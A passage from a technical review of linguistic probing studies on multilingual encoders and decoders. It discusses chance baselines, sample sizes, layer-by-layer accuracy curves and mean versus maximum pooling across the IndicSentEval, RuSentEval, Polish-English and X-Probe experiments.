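Aravapalli and colleagues swapped randomly chosen pairs of adjacent words and do not report checking whether the resulting sentences were still acceptable. Hindi and the other five languages also have fairly flexible word order, so IndicSentEval probably contains swaps that leave the sentence acceptable too.

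### Why raw scores are not comparable

A more basic problem with bigram shift in IndicSentEval is that a classifier that always answers "unchanged" should be right about 80% of the time, because Aravapalli and colleagues selected each sentence for a swap with probability 0.2. The paper does not give the actual counts, but in 95% of such random selections the figure should lie between 79.3% and 80.7% for the 12,202 Hindi sentences and between 78.4% and 81.6% for the 2,363 Urdu sentences.

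An accuracy of 85% means something quite different here than in the balanced English task. One way to see this is to calculate how much of the distance between chance and a perfect score a probe has covered:

(accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

For the English task this gives (0.85 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.7, and for IndicSentEval (0.85 − 0.8) / 0.2 = 0.25. Aravapalli and colleagues ran both the English and the Indic tasks and reported plain accuracy. This problem affects their layer-by-layer trends less, because the chance level stays the same within one language and task.

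Small samples add to the difficulty. Urdu has 356 sentences for object number, and Hindi has 398 for subject number. With five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves once as the test set, the Urdu probe trains on about 285 sentences. Base mBERT vectors have 768 numbers, so logistic regression has more weights than examples and can easily fit chance patterns in the training data. An Urdu score of 80% has a margin of about four points either way from sampling error alone, compared with less than one point for the 10,000 test sentences in RuSentEval.

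Scores on RuSentEval and the English tasks are not comparable either, even though the tasks are the same size. The table below gives percentage scores from Mikhailov and colleagues, all obtained with logistic regression. "Best encoder" is the highest score from any layer of any of the five multilingual transformers.

| Task | Language | Chance | Average of word vectors | Best encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
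| Tree depth | Russian | 32.9 | 35.7 | 46.5 |
| Tree depth | English | 17.9 | 30.0 | 42.7 |
| Subject number | Russian | 50.0 | 95.0 | 94.9 |
| Subject number | English | 50.0 | 76.6 | 90.7 |
| Tense | Russian | 50.0 | 95.1 | 99.8 |
| Tense | English | 50.0 | 81.2 | 89.1 |

The best encoder scored higher on tree depth in Russian than in English, but its Russian score was only 14 points above chance, compared with 25 points in English. A single depth accounts for 32.9% of the Russian sentences in the paper's own statistics, although the paper describes all the classes as balanced.

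Subject number is a more striking case, because in Russian an average of word vectors did as well as the best transformer. We therefore can't learn anything about the encoder from a score of 95%. The English score for averaged vectors is probably too low, since Conneau and colleagues reached 82.1% on the same task with averaged fastText vectors. Even with their figure, the gap between the languages is 13 points.

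Part of the gap may come from Russian itself. Nouns, adjectives and verbs all carry number endings, and fastText can pick these up because it builds its vectors partly from pieces of words. The Russian sentences in this task are also shorter (about 10 tokens, compared with 14 in English), which leaves fewer other nouns to obscure the target noun's number in the averaged vector. Mikhailov and colleagues also don't mention restricting each target noun to either the training or the test set, which Conneau and colleagues did to stop probes from memorising words.

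Languages also differ in how explicitly they mark a property. Kokot and Poelman (2025), in *Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations*, collected 8,620 questions in seven languages and tested whether a probe could separate yes/no questions from questions with words like "who" or "when". In Arabic, a classifier using only weighted counts of word pieces scored 97.4%, while the best probe on Glot500, a multilingual encoder, scored 85.7%. Arabic can mark yes/no questions with the particle "hal", which is easy to count. In Japanese, where both kinds of question can end in "ka", the classifier scored 64.1% and the probe 82.6%. Each language had at most about 200 test questions, so these figures are rough.

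Higher accuracy in one language can therefore come from the classes, the sentences or the grammar rather than the encoder. Reporting a simple baseline for each language reveals some of these effects.

### Polish and English side by side

Krasnowska-Kieraś and Wróblewska tried to remove as many of these differences as they could. They took sentences in both languages from Paralela, a corpus of nearly four million Polish–English sentence pairs, so that the two sets would have similar topics and styles. The test sentences are not translations of each other. They used the same set sizes, label rules and class balance for both languages, and put each target word form in only one of the training, validation and test sets. They released the data as *SCWAD-probing-data*.

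The table shows the percentage of correct answers for averaged fastText vectors and for LASER, Facebook's translation-based encoder.

| Task | Average, English | Average, Polish | LASER, English | LASER, Polish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | 72.3 | 67.4 | 86.0 | 86.7 |
| Word content | 46.7 | 45.8 | 59.8 | 49.0 |
| Tree depth | 33.0 | 30.1 | 39.5 | 40.0 |
| Top relations | 71.1 | 70.7 | 83.3 | 78.8 |
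| Passive voice | 89.5 | 91.9 | 92.9 | 95.4 |
| Tense | 84.5 | 88.9 | 92.2 | 96.9 |
| Subject number | 81.4 | 87.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Object number | 79.2 | 76.1 | 89.3 | 82.5 |
| Sentence type | 96.2 | 96.1 | 97.8 | 98.4 |

Averaged vectors again did better on subject number in the language with more endings, but by less than six points. This suggests that much of the Russian–English gap in RuSentEval came from the test sets. Object number showed the opposite pattern, and LASER scored almost seven points lower on it in Polish.

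LASER generally preserved the most linguistic information in both languages, excluding embeddings taken from the parser that had produced the labels. Krasnowska-Kieraś and Wróblewska also correlated each model's Polish and English scores across tasks, and the correlations were high for every model. They concluded that how well an embedding encodes one property relative to others depends little on the language.

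High correlations of this kind were almost certain, because word content has 750 classes and passive voice has two, so nearly any embedding will score lower on word content in both languages. Correlating the models within each task is a better test, because it shows whether the same models do well in both languages. Those correlations were also high for eight of the nine probing tasks. The exception was sentence type, where most scores were too close together to rank. But there were only eight embeddings, and two came from the parser. Those two scored very high on grammatical tasks in both languages, which could account for much of the agreement.

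Eger and colleagues later found far weaker agreement between English and their three other languages.

### The X-Probe experiment

In 2019, a common way to get a sentence encoder for French was to train one in English and then teach a French encoder to imitate it. Ravishankar and colleagues call this process mapping, and they built X-Probe to find out which linguistic properties it preserves. This is a narrower question than whether encoders represent different languages alike.

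They first trained six English encoders on inference, which means judging whether one sentence follows from another. Two were recurrent networks, one with maximum pooling and one with last-state pooling. Another two had the same designs with an added attention step. The last two were convolutional networks, which scan windows of three to five words, one with maximum pooling and one with mean pooling.

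For each of the other languages, they then carried out these steps:

1. Align the language's fastText word vectors with the English ones, using a bilingual dictionary, so that words with the same meaning have similar vectors.
2. Create a new encoder of the same design with random weights.
3. Give the frozen English encoder an English sentence and the new encoder its translation, and adjust the new encoder to bring the two outputs together.
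4. Freeze the new encoder and train probes on its sentence vectors.

The third step minimises the following loss:

L = ‖x − y‖ − λ(‖x′ − y‖ + ‖x − y′‖)

Here x is the vector of the English sentence and y is the vector of its translation. The vectors x′ and y′ are those of randomly chosen sentences in the two languages, and λ is 0.25. The first term pulls translations together, while the second pushes unrelated sentences apart so that the new encoder cannot minimize the loss by giving every sentence the same vector. Training stopped when accuracy on inference in the new language had not improved for two rounds.

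The translations came from the European Parliament for German, Spanish and French, and from the United Nations for Russian. Ravishankar and colleagues trained a second set of French encoders on the UN texts. The probe was a neural network with one hidden layer of 150 units and the same settings in every language.

The table gives accuracy in per cent for the recurrent encoder with maximum pooling. The English encoder is the original, and the other four are imitations of it. The French column is for the encoder trained on parliamentary text.

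| Task | English | German | Spanish | French | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | 51 | 68 | 67 | 61 | 65 |
| Word content | 30 | 28 | 28 | 31 | 22 |
| Bigram shift | 54 | 57 | 55 | 53 | 57 |
| Tree depth | 42 | 37 | 44 | 40 | 33 |
| Tense | 82 | 82 | 85 | 84 | 76 |
| Subject number | 73 | 69 | 76 | 80 | 61 |
| Object number | 65 | 64 | 69 | 70 | 57 |
| Odd man out | 50 | 51 | 53 | 50 | 51 |
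| Coordination inversion | 74 | 80 | 75 | 78 | 65 |

For the four recurrent and attention encoders, the imitations encoded sentence length better than the English original in every language. With attention and last-state pooling, for example, accuracy rose from 74% in English to between 84% and 87% in the other languages. The convolutional encoders stayed near 20% throughout. Ravishankar and colleagues suggest that their short windows capture little information about the length of a whole sentence, and that maximum pooling discards even more.

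Ravishankar and colleagues report that scores on both number tasks improved after mapping, but they improved only in Spanish and French. All six encoders scored slightly lower on object number in German than in English, and the Russian scores were lower still.

They suggest that length and number matter less for inference than for imitating another encoder's vectors, but admit that this does not explain how the imitation can contain more information than the original.

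The random starting weights may explain the results for length. Untrained recurrent networks already encode length well, as Conneau and colleagues' 73.3% showed. Training on inference may have removed some of this information from the English encoder, while the imitations started with it and were trained only to approximate the English vectors. Grammar may be enough to explain the results for number. In the Spanish "los perros negros ladraban" ("the black dogs were barking"), all four words are plural, so a probe has more clues than in English. German articles are less helpful, since "die" can be plural or feminine singular.

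Russian did worse on most tasks, although length was again an exception. Ravishankar and colleagues suspect the word vectors, since earlier work had matched Russian words with English ones much less accurately than French, German or Spanish words. The UN texts do not seem to be the cause, because the two French versions of this encoder were within three points of each other on every task, though this comparison would not reveal a fault in the Russian half of the UN corpus.

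The RuSentEval results support the view that the low Russian scores came from the encoders rather than the language. In RuSentEval, an average of ordinary Russian word vectors scored 95.0% on subject number, while no X-Probe encoder scored above 61% in Russian. The test sets differ, but a gap that large suggests that the words contained information about number and the mapped encoders lost it.

On the odd-man-out task, every encoder scored between 49% and 53% in every language. Ravishankar and colleagues conclude that none of them learned anything about it. The original English encoders were also at chance, so the mapping had no information about this task to preserve.

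The design cannot separate the effect of mapping from the effect of language, because the original encoder is used only for English and the imitations only for the other languages. Comparisons between English and another language also differ in test sentences, parser and training text. The imitations were trained on up to two million translated sentences that were not used to train the English encoder. Eger and colleagues similarly object that the results may depend on the mapping technique.

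The experiments lacked a control in which a second English encoder is trained from random weights to imitate the first. If that encoder also encoded length better than the original, the mapping would be responsible for the difference. Probing averaged word vectors in each language would have shown how much of the advantage in French and Spanish was already present in the words. The test sets don't depend on the mapping, and researchers have since used them to study other ways of pooling, including DCT coefficients.

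## Accuracy layer by layer in multilingual models

Researchers often use a layer sweep to see how the choice of layer affects a probe's accuracy. They repeat the same test at every layer, with the same sentences, pooling rule and type of classifier. A graph of accuracy against layer number is called a probing curve, and the layer with the highest accuracy is called the "best layer" for the property being tested.

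Testing every task on every layer of several models requires many probes. Mikhailov and colleagues ran the ten English tasks and 14 Russian tasks of their own on five 12-layer models, which makes 1,440 combinations of task, model and layer. They trained both a logistic regression and a small neural network for each combination.

Each layer receives only the previous layer's output, so it can't recover information about the sentence that earlier layers have lost. When probe accuracy rises from one layer to the next, the information has therefore moved into a form the probe can use after pooling. A drop in accuracy may mean that the information is gone, or just that it has become harder for the probe to extract.

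### The order reported for BERT

Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah reported the best-known layer pattern in *What Does BERT Learn about the Structure of Language?* (2019). In BERT, surface features were easiest to read in the bottom layers, syntactic features in the middle and semantic features at the top. BERT also needed deeper layers to track agreement between a subject and a verb that were far apart. The survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022) treats the three-stage pattern as confirmed.

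Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, reached a similar conclusion with probes on words and phrases instead of whole sentences. They used two measures:

- The probe learns a weighted mixture of all the layers, and the weights show which layers it relies on most.
- The probe receives the layers cumulatively, from the bottom up, and the researchers note where its score improves.

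On both measures, BERT followed the order of a traditional language-processing program, which labels parts of speech before it works out sentence structure and meaning. This order held on average, but in individual sentences BERT sometimes used higher-level information, such as who did what to whom, to determine a word's part of speech.

In the BERT pattern, surface properties are easiest to read at early layers, followed by syntax and then semantics at later ones. The multilingual results support surface properties coming first much more strongly than they support syntax coming before semantics.

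### Five encoders in Russian and English

Mikhailov and colleagues tested five encoders: mBERT, XLM-R, LaBSE, MiniLM and the encoder half of mBART. MiniLM is a compact model trained to imitate a larger one, and mBART is a Facebook model trained to restore damaged text. All the probes used mean pooling.

The table shows the highest accuracy of logistic regression in per cent, with the best layer in brackets. (The paper's main table appears to have mBERT's two scores for swapped words the wrong way round, so the figures here come from its detailed results.)

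| Task | Language | mBERT | LaBSE | XLM-R | MiniLM | mBART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | Russian | 91.3 (2) | 93.3 (1) | 94.5 (2) | 94.1 (2) | 96.2 (4) |
| Sentence length | English | 96.3 (2) | 96.6 (1) | 95.8 (2) | 96.1 (3) | 97.3 (3) |
| Word content | Russian | 84.8 (2) | 85.8 (1) | 82.6 (1) | 72.8 (1) | 88.0 (1) |
| Word content | English | 92.6 (1) | 93.7 (1) | 89.8 (1) | 82.3 (1) | 93.8 (1) |
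| Swapped words | Russian | 81.8 (10) | 82.6 (5) | 86.9 (9) | 80.5 (9) | 78.6 (12) |
| Swapped words | English | 84.8 (8) | 84.4 (5) | 85.7 (10) | 79.3 (8) | 83.8 (12) |
| Tree depth | Russian | 44.7 (6) | 46.1 (4) | 46.5 (5) | 44.8 (7) | 45.8 (11) |
| Tree depth | English | 41.2 (5) | 42.7 (5) | 41.8 (7) | 40.9 (7) | 41.2 (12) |
| Tense | Russian | 99.5 (8) | 99.8 (5) | 99.8 (5) | 98.2 (7) | 99.6 (7) |
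| Tense | English | 88.9 (8) | 88.8 (6) | 88.8 (9) | 87.3 (5) | 89.1 (9) |
| Subject number | Russian | 90.5 (7) | 92.9 (3) | 94.9 (11) | 94.2 (12) | 93.1 (10) |
| Subject number | English | 87.8 (7) | 90.7 (12) | 86.9 (10) | 85.6 (6) | 87.3 (9) |
| Object number | Russian | 82.8 (6) | 82.5 (2) | 83.7 (10) | 77.8 (10) | 81.5 (7) |
| Object number | English | 86.2 (6) | 85.4 (3) | 86.0 (8) | 85.2 (6) | 85.9 (9) |

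Accuracy on length and word content peaks in layers 1 to 4 in every model and both languages. It then falls, except in mBART, where most layers preserve these properties well. This matches what Jawahar and colleagues found in BERT.

The order of syntax and semantics is much less clear. Averaging the best layers over the five models and all 24 tasks, including those not in the table, gives the following figures:

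| Type of task | English | Russian |
|---|---|---|
| Surface | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Syntactic | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Semantic | 8.0 | 6.4 |

Semantic tasks peak slightly later than syntactic ones in English and slightly earlier in Russian. Much of this difference comes from the choice of tasks. The English semantic set includes odd man out and coordination inversion, which a probe can't solve from individual words, while the Russian set tests only grammatical features such as gender, voice and aspect. On the tasks that the two languages share, semantic tasks peak slightly earlier than syntactic ones in both languages, at an average layer of 7.5 versus 7.9 in English and 7.3 versus 7.8 in Russian.

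The tasks on which averaged word vectors score close to chance are the most informative about layers, because the model has to combine words to solve them. In English these are swapped words, odd man out and coordination inversion. In four of the models, accuracy on all three peaks between layers 8 and 12. In LaBSE it peaks at layers 5, 7 and 8. Accuracy peaks at similar layers across the three tasks, even though one counts as syntactic and the other two as semantic.

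### Why LaBSE and mBART differ

LaBSE detects swapped words best at layer 5 in both languages, while the other models do so at layers 8 to 12. This may be because LaBSE was trained on translation pairs. Good translations often have a different word order, so this training does not reward the upper layers for preserving it. LaBSE's training objective and official embedding use only the start marker's final vector, but Mikhailov and colleagues averaged all the tokens. Their last-layer scores therefore come mostly from vectors that the official embedding leaves out.

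In mBART, accuracy is highest at the last layer for swapped words and at one of the last two layers for tree depth. This fits the model's training, in which the decoder rebuilds the text from the encoder's final output, so that output has to contain the words and their order.

Mikhailov and colleagues conclude that these two models do not fit the usual account, in which the middle layers encode syntax and the top layers encode semantics. They suggest that the layer pattern may depend on the architecture and the training task. BERT, mBERT and XLM-R all learned mainly by filling in hidden words, so their similar curves are weak evidence about encoders trained in other ways.

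LaBSE's results for subject number look even stranger, since its best layer is 12 in English but 3 in Russian. One reason may be that averaged word vectors already beat LaBSE's best score on the Russian task, while in English the layers have more room to improve on them. But this can't be the whole explanation, because XLM-R and MiniLM do best on the Russian task at layers 11 and 12.

LaBSE's probing accuracy for Russian falls in the lower and middle layers and rises again between layers 8 and 12. Reporting only the best layer hides this second rise and makes the two languages look more different than they are.

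### When the best layer means little

If a model's vectors are equally informative from layer 5 to layer 12, chance determines which of the eight layers scores highest. If each layer is equally likely to come first, two languages will have different best layers seven times out of eight, even though the model treats them identically.

Many of the Russian and English curves have a flat stretch of this kind. With 10,000 test sentences and an accuracy of about 87%, one score has a margin of error of roughly 0.7 points. The margin for a difference between two layers can be smaller, because both probes label the same sentences, but a gap of a tenth of a point still means very little.

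Changing the classifier shows which best layers are stable. The table compares logistic regression with the small neural network for six cases.

| Model and task | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| LaBSE, Russian tense | 99.8 (layer 5) | 99.9 (layer 10) |
| mBERT, Russian tense | 99.5 (layer 8) | 99.4 (layer 4) |
| LaBSE, English object number | 85.4 (layer 3) | 86.4 (layer 10) |
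| XLM-R, English subject number | 86.9 (layer 10) | 86.6 (layer 6) |
| LaBSE, English swapped words | 84.4 (layer 5) | 84.7 (layer 6) |
| XLM-R, Russian swapped words | 86.9 (layer 9) | 87.6 (layer 9) |

Changing the classifier moves LaBSE's best layer for Russian tense from 5 to 10, for a gain of 0.1 points, or about ten sentences. The best layer for swapped words never moves by more than one in any of the five models or either language, so LaBSE's early peak on that task is reliable. LaBSE's best layers for subject number also still differ between languages, at 11 in English and 3 in Russian.

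Mikhailov and colleagues tested the differences in accuracy between layers with a bootstrap, which draws many new test sets at random from the original one, allowing repeats, and recalculates the difference each time. If the sign of the difference keeps changing, the difference could easily be due to chance. They found that differences were typically significant where accuracy was rising from layer to layer and insignificant around its peak. They report this only in words, without p-values.

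They infer that a model has acquired the necessary knowledge by the peak and generally doesn't lose it in higher layers. The test doesn't support so strong a claim. If accuracy falls by 0.3 points at each of seven steps, the total fall of 2.1 points would probably be significant even if no single step was. The claim also conflicts with their description of the curves for length and word content, which peak early and then decline.

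Reporting every layer statistically indistinguishable from the best one would be more useful than reporting only the best. For Russian tense in LaBSE, that might include half the model's layers.

### One probe for all the layers

Mikhailov and colleagues also compared the layers by training a single linear probe on all of them at once. They joined the layers' vectors end to end, which for mBERT gives 12 × 768 = 9,216 numbers per sentence, and penalized large weights so that the probe would rely on fewer numbers. They then ranked the numbers by importance and counted how many of the top 20% came from each layer.

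For sentence length, most of the highest accuracies came from layers 1 to 4, except in mBART, where they came from all layers. For swapped words, they came from the middle and upper layers of mBERT, XLM-R and MiniLM, from layer 12 of mBART, and from lower layers of LaBSE (2 to 4 in Russian and 4 to 7 in English). For tree depth, they were spread over most layers of every model except mBART, so the best layer found in the sweep hardly shows where the property is encoded.

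This method also found the split in LaBSE's results for subject number, with Russian at layers 1 to 4 and English at layers 10 to 12. For tense, the order was reversed, with English at layers 1 to 4 and Russian at layers 10 to 12, so LaBSE does not consistently process Russian grammar earlier than English. In the sweep, tense peaked at layer 5 in Russian and layer 6 in English. The two methods can disagree like this when many layers contain the same information, because a probe with access to all of them can use almost any of them.

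### Recurrent models in seven languages

The earlier *Multilingual Probing of Deep Pre-Trained Contextual Encoders* (Ravishankar, Gökırmak and colleagues, 2019) covered more languages but fewer layers. It used Wikipedia sentences in English, French, German, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Finnish. The layer comparison used ELMo, a recurrent language model with a separate version for each language. ELMo has a bottom layer that builds word vectors from characters and two recurrent layers above it. The researchers probed each layer and the average of all three, always with mean pooling.

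Accuracy changed noticeably from the word vectors to the recurrent layers, especially for detecting swapped words. The differences between the two recurrent layers were much less clear. Accuracy on sentence length was poor in the higher layers, as in most of the transformers. Averaging the three layers improved accuracy on some tasks, such as coordination inversion, but Ravishankar, Gökırmak and colleagues were not sure the gain was meaningful.

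These results show that accuracy for sentence length also peaks early in recurrent models and in languages such as Turkish and Finnish. However, the ELMo models have only three layers, too few to show whether syntax comes before semantics. The results also don't show how one multilingual model handles several languages, since each ELMo model was trained on only one.

The same paper tested two multilingual transformers, mBERT and XLM, but reports no comparison of their layers. The probes used only the start marker's vector, and on word content they scored close to zero in every language. Ravishankar, Gökırmak and colleagues took the low scores on this and other surface tasks as a sign that attention retains low-level information less well than recurrence does. The later sweep by Mikhailov and colleagues makes this unlikely, at least for mBERT. With mean pooling at layer 1, their probe identified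 the right English word out of 1,000 in 92.6% of sentences. The low scores therefore probably come from the choice of vector.

### Nine models in six South Asian languages

Aravapalli and colleagues extended the layer sweep to decoders and to the six languages of IndicSentEval. They tested nine models:

- Four are multilingual encoders: mBERT, XLM-R, InfoXLM (a relative of XLM-R whose training included translations) and the encoder half of Google's mT5.
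- Three are multilingual decoders: BLOOM, mGPT and XGLM.
- Two are encoders trained mainly on Indian languages: IndicBERT and MuRIL.

All the probes were logistic regressions on mean-pooled vectors. For the main results, Aravapalli and colleagues averaged the accuracies within each of the three groups. They also ran five of the English tasks on all nine models. The table summarises the trends from the lowest layer to the highest.

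| Task | English, all models | Indic languages, encoders | Indic languages, decoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | Falls | Falls | Rises |
| Tree depth | Highest in the middle | Highest in the middle for Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam; otherwise unclear | No clear trend |
| Swapped words | Rises | Generally rises | Rises in Hindi and Urdu; falls in Kannada, Malayalam and Telugu |
| Subject number | Highest in later layers | Highest in the middle for Hindi, Malayalam, Marathi and Telugu | Rises in Hindi, Kannada and Telugu |
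| Object number | Highest in later layers | Rises in Hindi and Marathi | Rises in Hindi, Kannada and Telugu |

English results largely follow the familiar order in all nine models, including the decoders. The boundary between syntax and semantics is unclear even in English, because accuracy on swapped words, a syntactic task, keeps rising towards the top layers. In the decoders, accuracy on sentence length falls across the layers, which agrees with Cheng and colleagues' results for models such as Llama-3-8B.

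For the Indic languages, accuracy on the three extra tasks, which test the main verb's gender, number and person, was usually highest at the last layer, but in Marathi and Urdu it was higher at the first layers. Aravapalli and colleagues suggest that the verb features are easy to read in those two languages and need little processing. In their more detailed results, however, the exception is Telugu instead, for gender and person.

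The reversed trend for sentence length in decoders is the most surprising result. Aravapalli and colleagues suggest that it comes from the decoders' one-way design and the small share of these languages in the training text. The design alone can't explain it, because the same decoders show the usual falling curve in English. The effect may not occur in all three decoders. The main results give only their average, which one model with a strong trend can dominate, and the discussion of individual models mentions the reversal only for BLOOM.

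Scarce training data is a more plausible cause, but it does not fully explain the pattern. The encoders were also trained on relatively little text in most of these languages, yet their length curves fell as usual. Training several decoders on different amounts of Hindi and comparing their curves would test this directly.

Some of the variation may be noise. Five languages have eight tasks each and one has five, which gives 405 curves across nine models, and some of those will show a trend by chance. Some of the number tasks also have very few sentences. Aravapalli and colleagues don't report testing whether the differences between layers are larger than chance would produce. The trends for sentence length and swapped words are more reliable, since those tasks have more than 2,000 sentences in every language.

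Aravapalli and colleagues also altered the test sentences in 13 ways, for example by deleting all the verbs or shuffling the words, and divided the accuracy on the altered sentences by the accuracy on the originals. On sentence length, the early layers lost the most accuracy in all six languages. On tree depth, the middle layers generally lost the most, except in Telugu, where layers 10 to 12 lost the most. The encoders had done best at roughly these layers, so these layers had more accuracy to lose.

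Even so, these losses do not show which words a layer uses to encode a property. Shuffling does not change the number of words, yet it roughly halved accuracy on sentence length. The probes were trained on normal sentences, and scrambled ones probably produce vectors that differ in many other ways.

### What the wider literature finds

In *The Grammar of Transformers*, Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) reviewed 337 articles, published up to July 2025, on syntax in transformer language models. In 56 probing studies, they could identify where in the model syntactic information was easiest to read, which was most often the middle layers. They note that this agrees with Skean and others (2025).

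The studies in the review usually describe the middle layers as having the strongest signal, but not the only one. Graichen and colleagues therefore favour a gradual, overlapping change from surface cues to deeper structure over the strict pipeline they associate with Jawahar and colleagues. The results for Russian and English also fit a gradual change better, because information about tree depth is spread over most layers and accuracy on several syntactic and semantic tasks peaks in the same layers.

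The count of 56 studies is weaker evidence than it may seem. Graichen and colleagues point out that the boundary between "middle" and "upper" layers is somewhat subjective and varies between papers. Layer 8 of 12, where several models detect swapped words best, could be called either. The studies also overlap in the models they test. BERT accounts for 30% of the results in the whole review, and BERT and its variants for 58%. If many papers find the same peak in the same model, they are stronger evidence about that model than about transformers in general.

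The review covers many languages, but 69% of its articles test only English, and 91% include it. It doesn't break down its best-layer counts by language, so they can't show whether the middle-layer peak is as common in other languages.

### Syntax and meaning in a very large decoder

In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) avoid some of the problems of layer sweeps by comparing distances between sentences instead of training a probe at each layer. They studied DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter decoder. They built about 2,000 pairs of English sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech but unrelated meanings, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush". They also paired the original sentences with paraphrases, such as "We must carefully observe the rules" and "The rules must be followed with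 care".

Their measure asks whether two sentences that are close together have partners that are also close together:

S = 1 − (R₁ + R₂) / N²

Here N is the number of pairs. For each original sentence, the method finds its nearest neighbour among the originals, ranks all the partners by their distance from that sentence's partner, and records the rank of the neighbour's partner. R₁ is the sum of these ranks, and R₂ is the same sum with the two sets exchanged. If the sets are unrelated, the average rank is about N/2, so R₁ and R₂ are each about N²/2 and S is close to 0. If the nearest neighbours always match, every rank is 1 and S is 1 − 2/N, or 0.999 for 2,000 pairs.

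When Acevedo and colleagues concatenated the last six token vectors, S was above 0.7 at every layer for sentences with the same grammatical pattern. With averaging, S was lower but stayed above 0.4 at every layer. For paraphrases, S was low in the early layers and high in the central ones, and it clearly fell only at the last layer. Two smaller decoders, Qwen2-7B and Gemma 3 12B, gave broadly similar results, though in Gemma the similarity of paraphrases rose earlier and then dipped.

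In these models, therefore, syntax is already detectable before the middle layers, and meaning is clearest in the middle layers instead of at the top. Part of the disagreement with the BERT pattern comes from what "semantic" and "syntactic" refer to. The "semantic" probing tasks mostly test tense and number, which words and endings often reveal, while paraphrases test the meaning of the whole sentence. Acevedo and colleagues' measure of syntax is also fairly shallow. Word vectors already contain information about parts of speech, so two sentences with the same part-of-speech sequence should have similar representations from the earliest layers.

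The sentences had at most ten words, and all the tests of syntax were in English. To test meaning, Acevedo and colleagues also compared the English sentences with translations into Arabic, Chinese, German, Italian, Spanish and Turkish. The similarity changed across the layers much as it did for English paraphrases.

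## Mean, maximum, first-token and last-token pooling

In the layer sweeps, researchers kept one pooling rule, usually the mean, and changed the layer. Few researchers have kept the model and layer fixed and compared pooling rules on the standard probing tasks, and the fullest comparisons use recurrent encoders from 2018 and 2019. More recent comparisons use decoder models, but they mostly test search, topic clustering or concepts such as sentiment, not grammar.

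### Last state or maximum in recurrent encoders

Conneau and colleagues built two versions of each recurrent encoder, one with last-state pooling and one with maximum pooling. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on English sentences, with last-state pooling to the left of the arrow and maximum pooling to the right.

| Task | Untrained | Translation | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | 36.7 → 73.3 | 83.5 → 80.1 | 75.9 → 71.7 |
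| Word content | 43.8 → 88.8 | 55.6 → 58.3 | 47.3 → 87.3 |
| Bigram shift | 49.8 → 70.6 | 62.3 → 73.7 | 54.5 → 65.1 |
| Tree depth | 28.5 → 46.2 | 42.4 → 51.7 | 32.7 → 41.6 |
| Top constituents | 76.3 → 71.8 | 81.6 → 81.9 | 70.5 → 70.5 |
| Odd man out | 51.1 → 73.3 | 52.0 → 73.2 | 53.3 → 62.1 |

In the translation network, replacing the last state with maximum pooling raised the score on tree depth by 9 points and on odd man out by 21, but lowered it on length by 3. Conneau and colleagues' figures also show the last state doing better on top constituents in the untrained network, one trained to rebuild its input, and one trained to predict the next sentence, although they concluded that it has the advantage only on length. This may be because the labels for top constituents include the final punctuation mark, where the network computes its last state.

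Conneau and colleagues trained each translation network with its own pooling rule, so the two networks differ in their weights as well as their pooling. Only the untrained pair isolates the effect of the pooling rule, apart from differences in the random weights, and in that pair, maximum pooling doubles the scores on length and word content. An untrained recurrent network probably loses most traces of the early words before it reaches the end of the sentence, whereas maximum pooling takes values from every position. Training can teach the network to carry information to its last state. Translation and inference training both did this for length, but inference training did very little for word content.

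The gain on odd man out is suspect because faulty handling of padding may have inflated the scores. Maximum pooling is especially vulnerable because a padding position can supply the largest value in any dimension of the vector.

The gain on tree depth has better support. Ravishankar and colleagues also compared the two rules in X-Probe, using recurrent encoders that they trained on natural language inference in English and then mapped to other languages. Maximum pooling raised tree-depth accuracy by three to eight points in all five languages. In English, it raised word-content accuracy from 11% to 30%.

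On sentence length, X-Probe and the earlier results conflict. The table uses the same arrows, again in per cent.

| Language | Recurrent encoder | Recurrent encoder with attention |
|---|---|---|
| English | 38 → 51 | 74 → 70 |
| German | 44 → 68 | 87 → 85 |
| Spanish | 54 → 67 | 85 → 82 |
| French | 47 → 61 | 86 → 84 |
| Russian | 45 → 65 | 84 → 82 |

With X-Probe's plain recurrent encoder, probes predict sentence length better from max pooling than from the last state in every language. Conneau and colleagues found the opposite in every network they trained. When an attention step is added to the X-Probe encoder, the last state gives better results there too, so neither method is better for length in general.

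The training task can't explain the conflict, because Conneau and colleagues' inference networks also did better with the last state. The test sentences probably can't explain it either, because Ravishankar and colleagues also ran their English encoders on the original English tasks and mention only small differences, on word content and tree depth.

The probes are a more likely cause. Conneau and colleagues tuned the probe's settings for each task, while Ravishankar and colleagues used the same settings throughout, partly to save time. An untuned probe may miss length information that the last state contains in a less direct form. The encoders' training may also matter. In Conneau and colleagues' untrained network, maximum pooling scores far higher on length than the last state, as it does in X-Probe, so the X-Probe encoders may never have learned to keep length information in the last state.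 Training new, tuned probes on the same X-Probe vectors would help decide between these explanations.

In Ravishankar and colleagues' probing experiments, switching between maximum and mean pooling changed the recurrent encoder's length score in German by 24 points, but changed none of the convolutional encoders' scores by more than nine. Their statement that pooling mattered more for the convolutional encoders than for the others therefore doesn't hold for the probing scores.

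### What averaging keeps and loses

For a linear probe, averaging the tokens has a simple consequence. With n tokens,

w·s + b = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n + b

With mean pooling, the probe in effect gives every token a score and averages the scores. This suits properties that leave traces on many tokens, such as tense in a sentence with several verbs, but it suits local properties less well. If two swapped words each score 5 and all other tokens score 0, the average is 1 in a sentence of ten tokens and 0.4 in a sentence of 25, so the swap is harder to detect in the longer sentence. Maximum pooling avoids this dilution only if a single dimension of the token vectors carries the signal, because it takes the maximum of each dimension separately.

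Averaging also discards the link between a feature and the token that had it. A probe can detect from the average that a sentence contains one singular and one plural noun, but it needs further information to identify which is the subject.

Word order can survive averaging only under certain conditions. Suppose a model marks the subject by adding a fixed vector u to it and marks the object by adding a fixed vector v. The average for "dog bites man" is then

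(dog + u + bites + man + v) / 3

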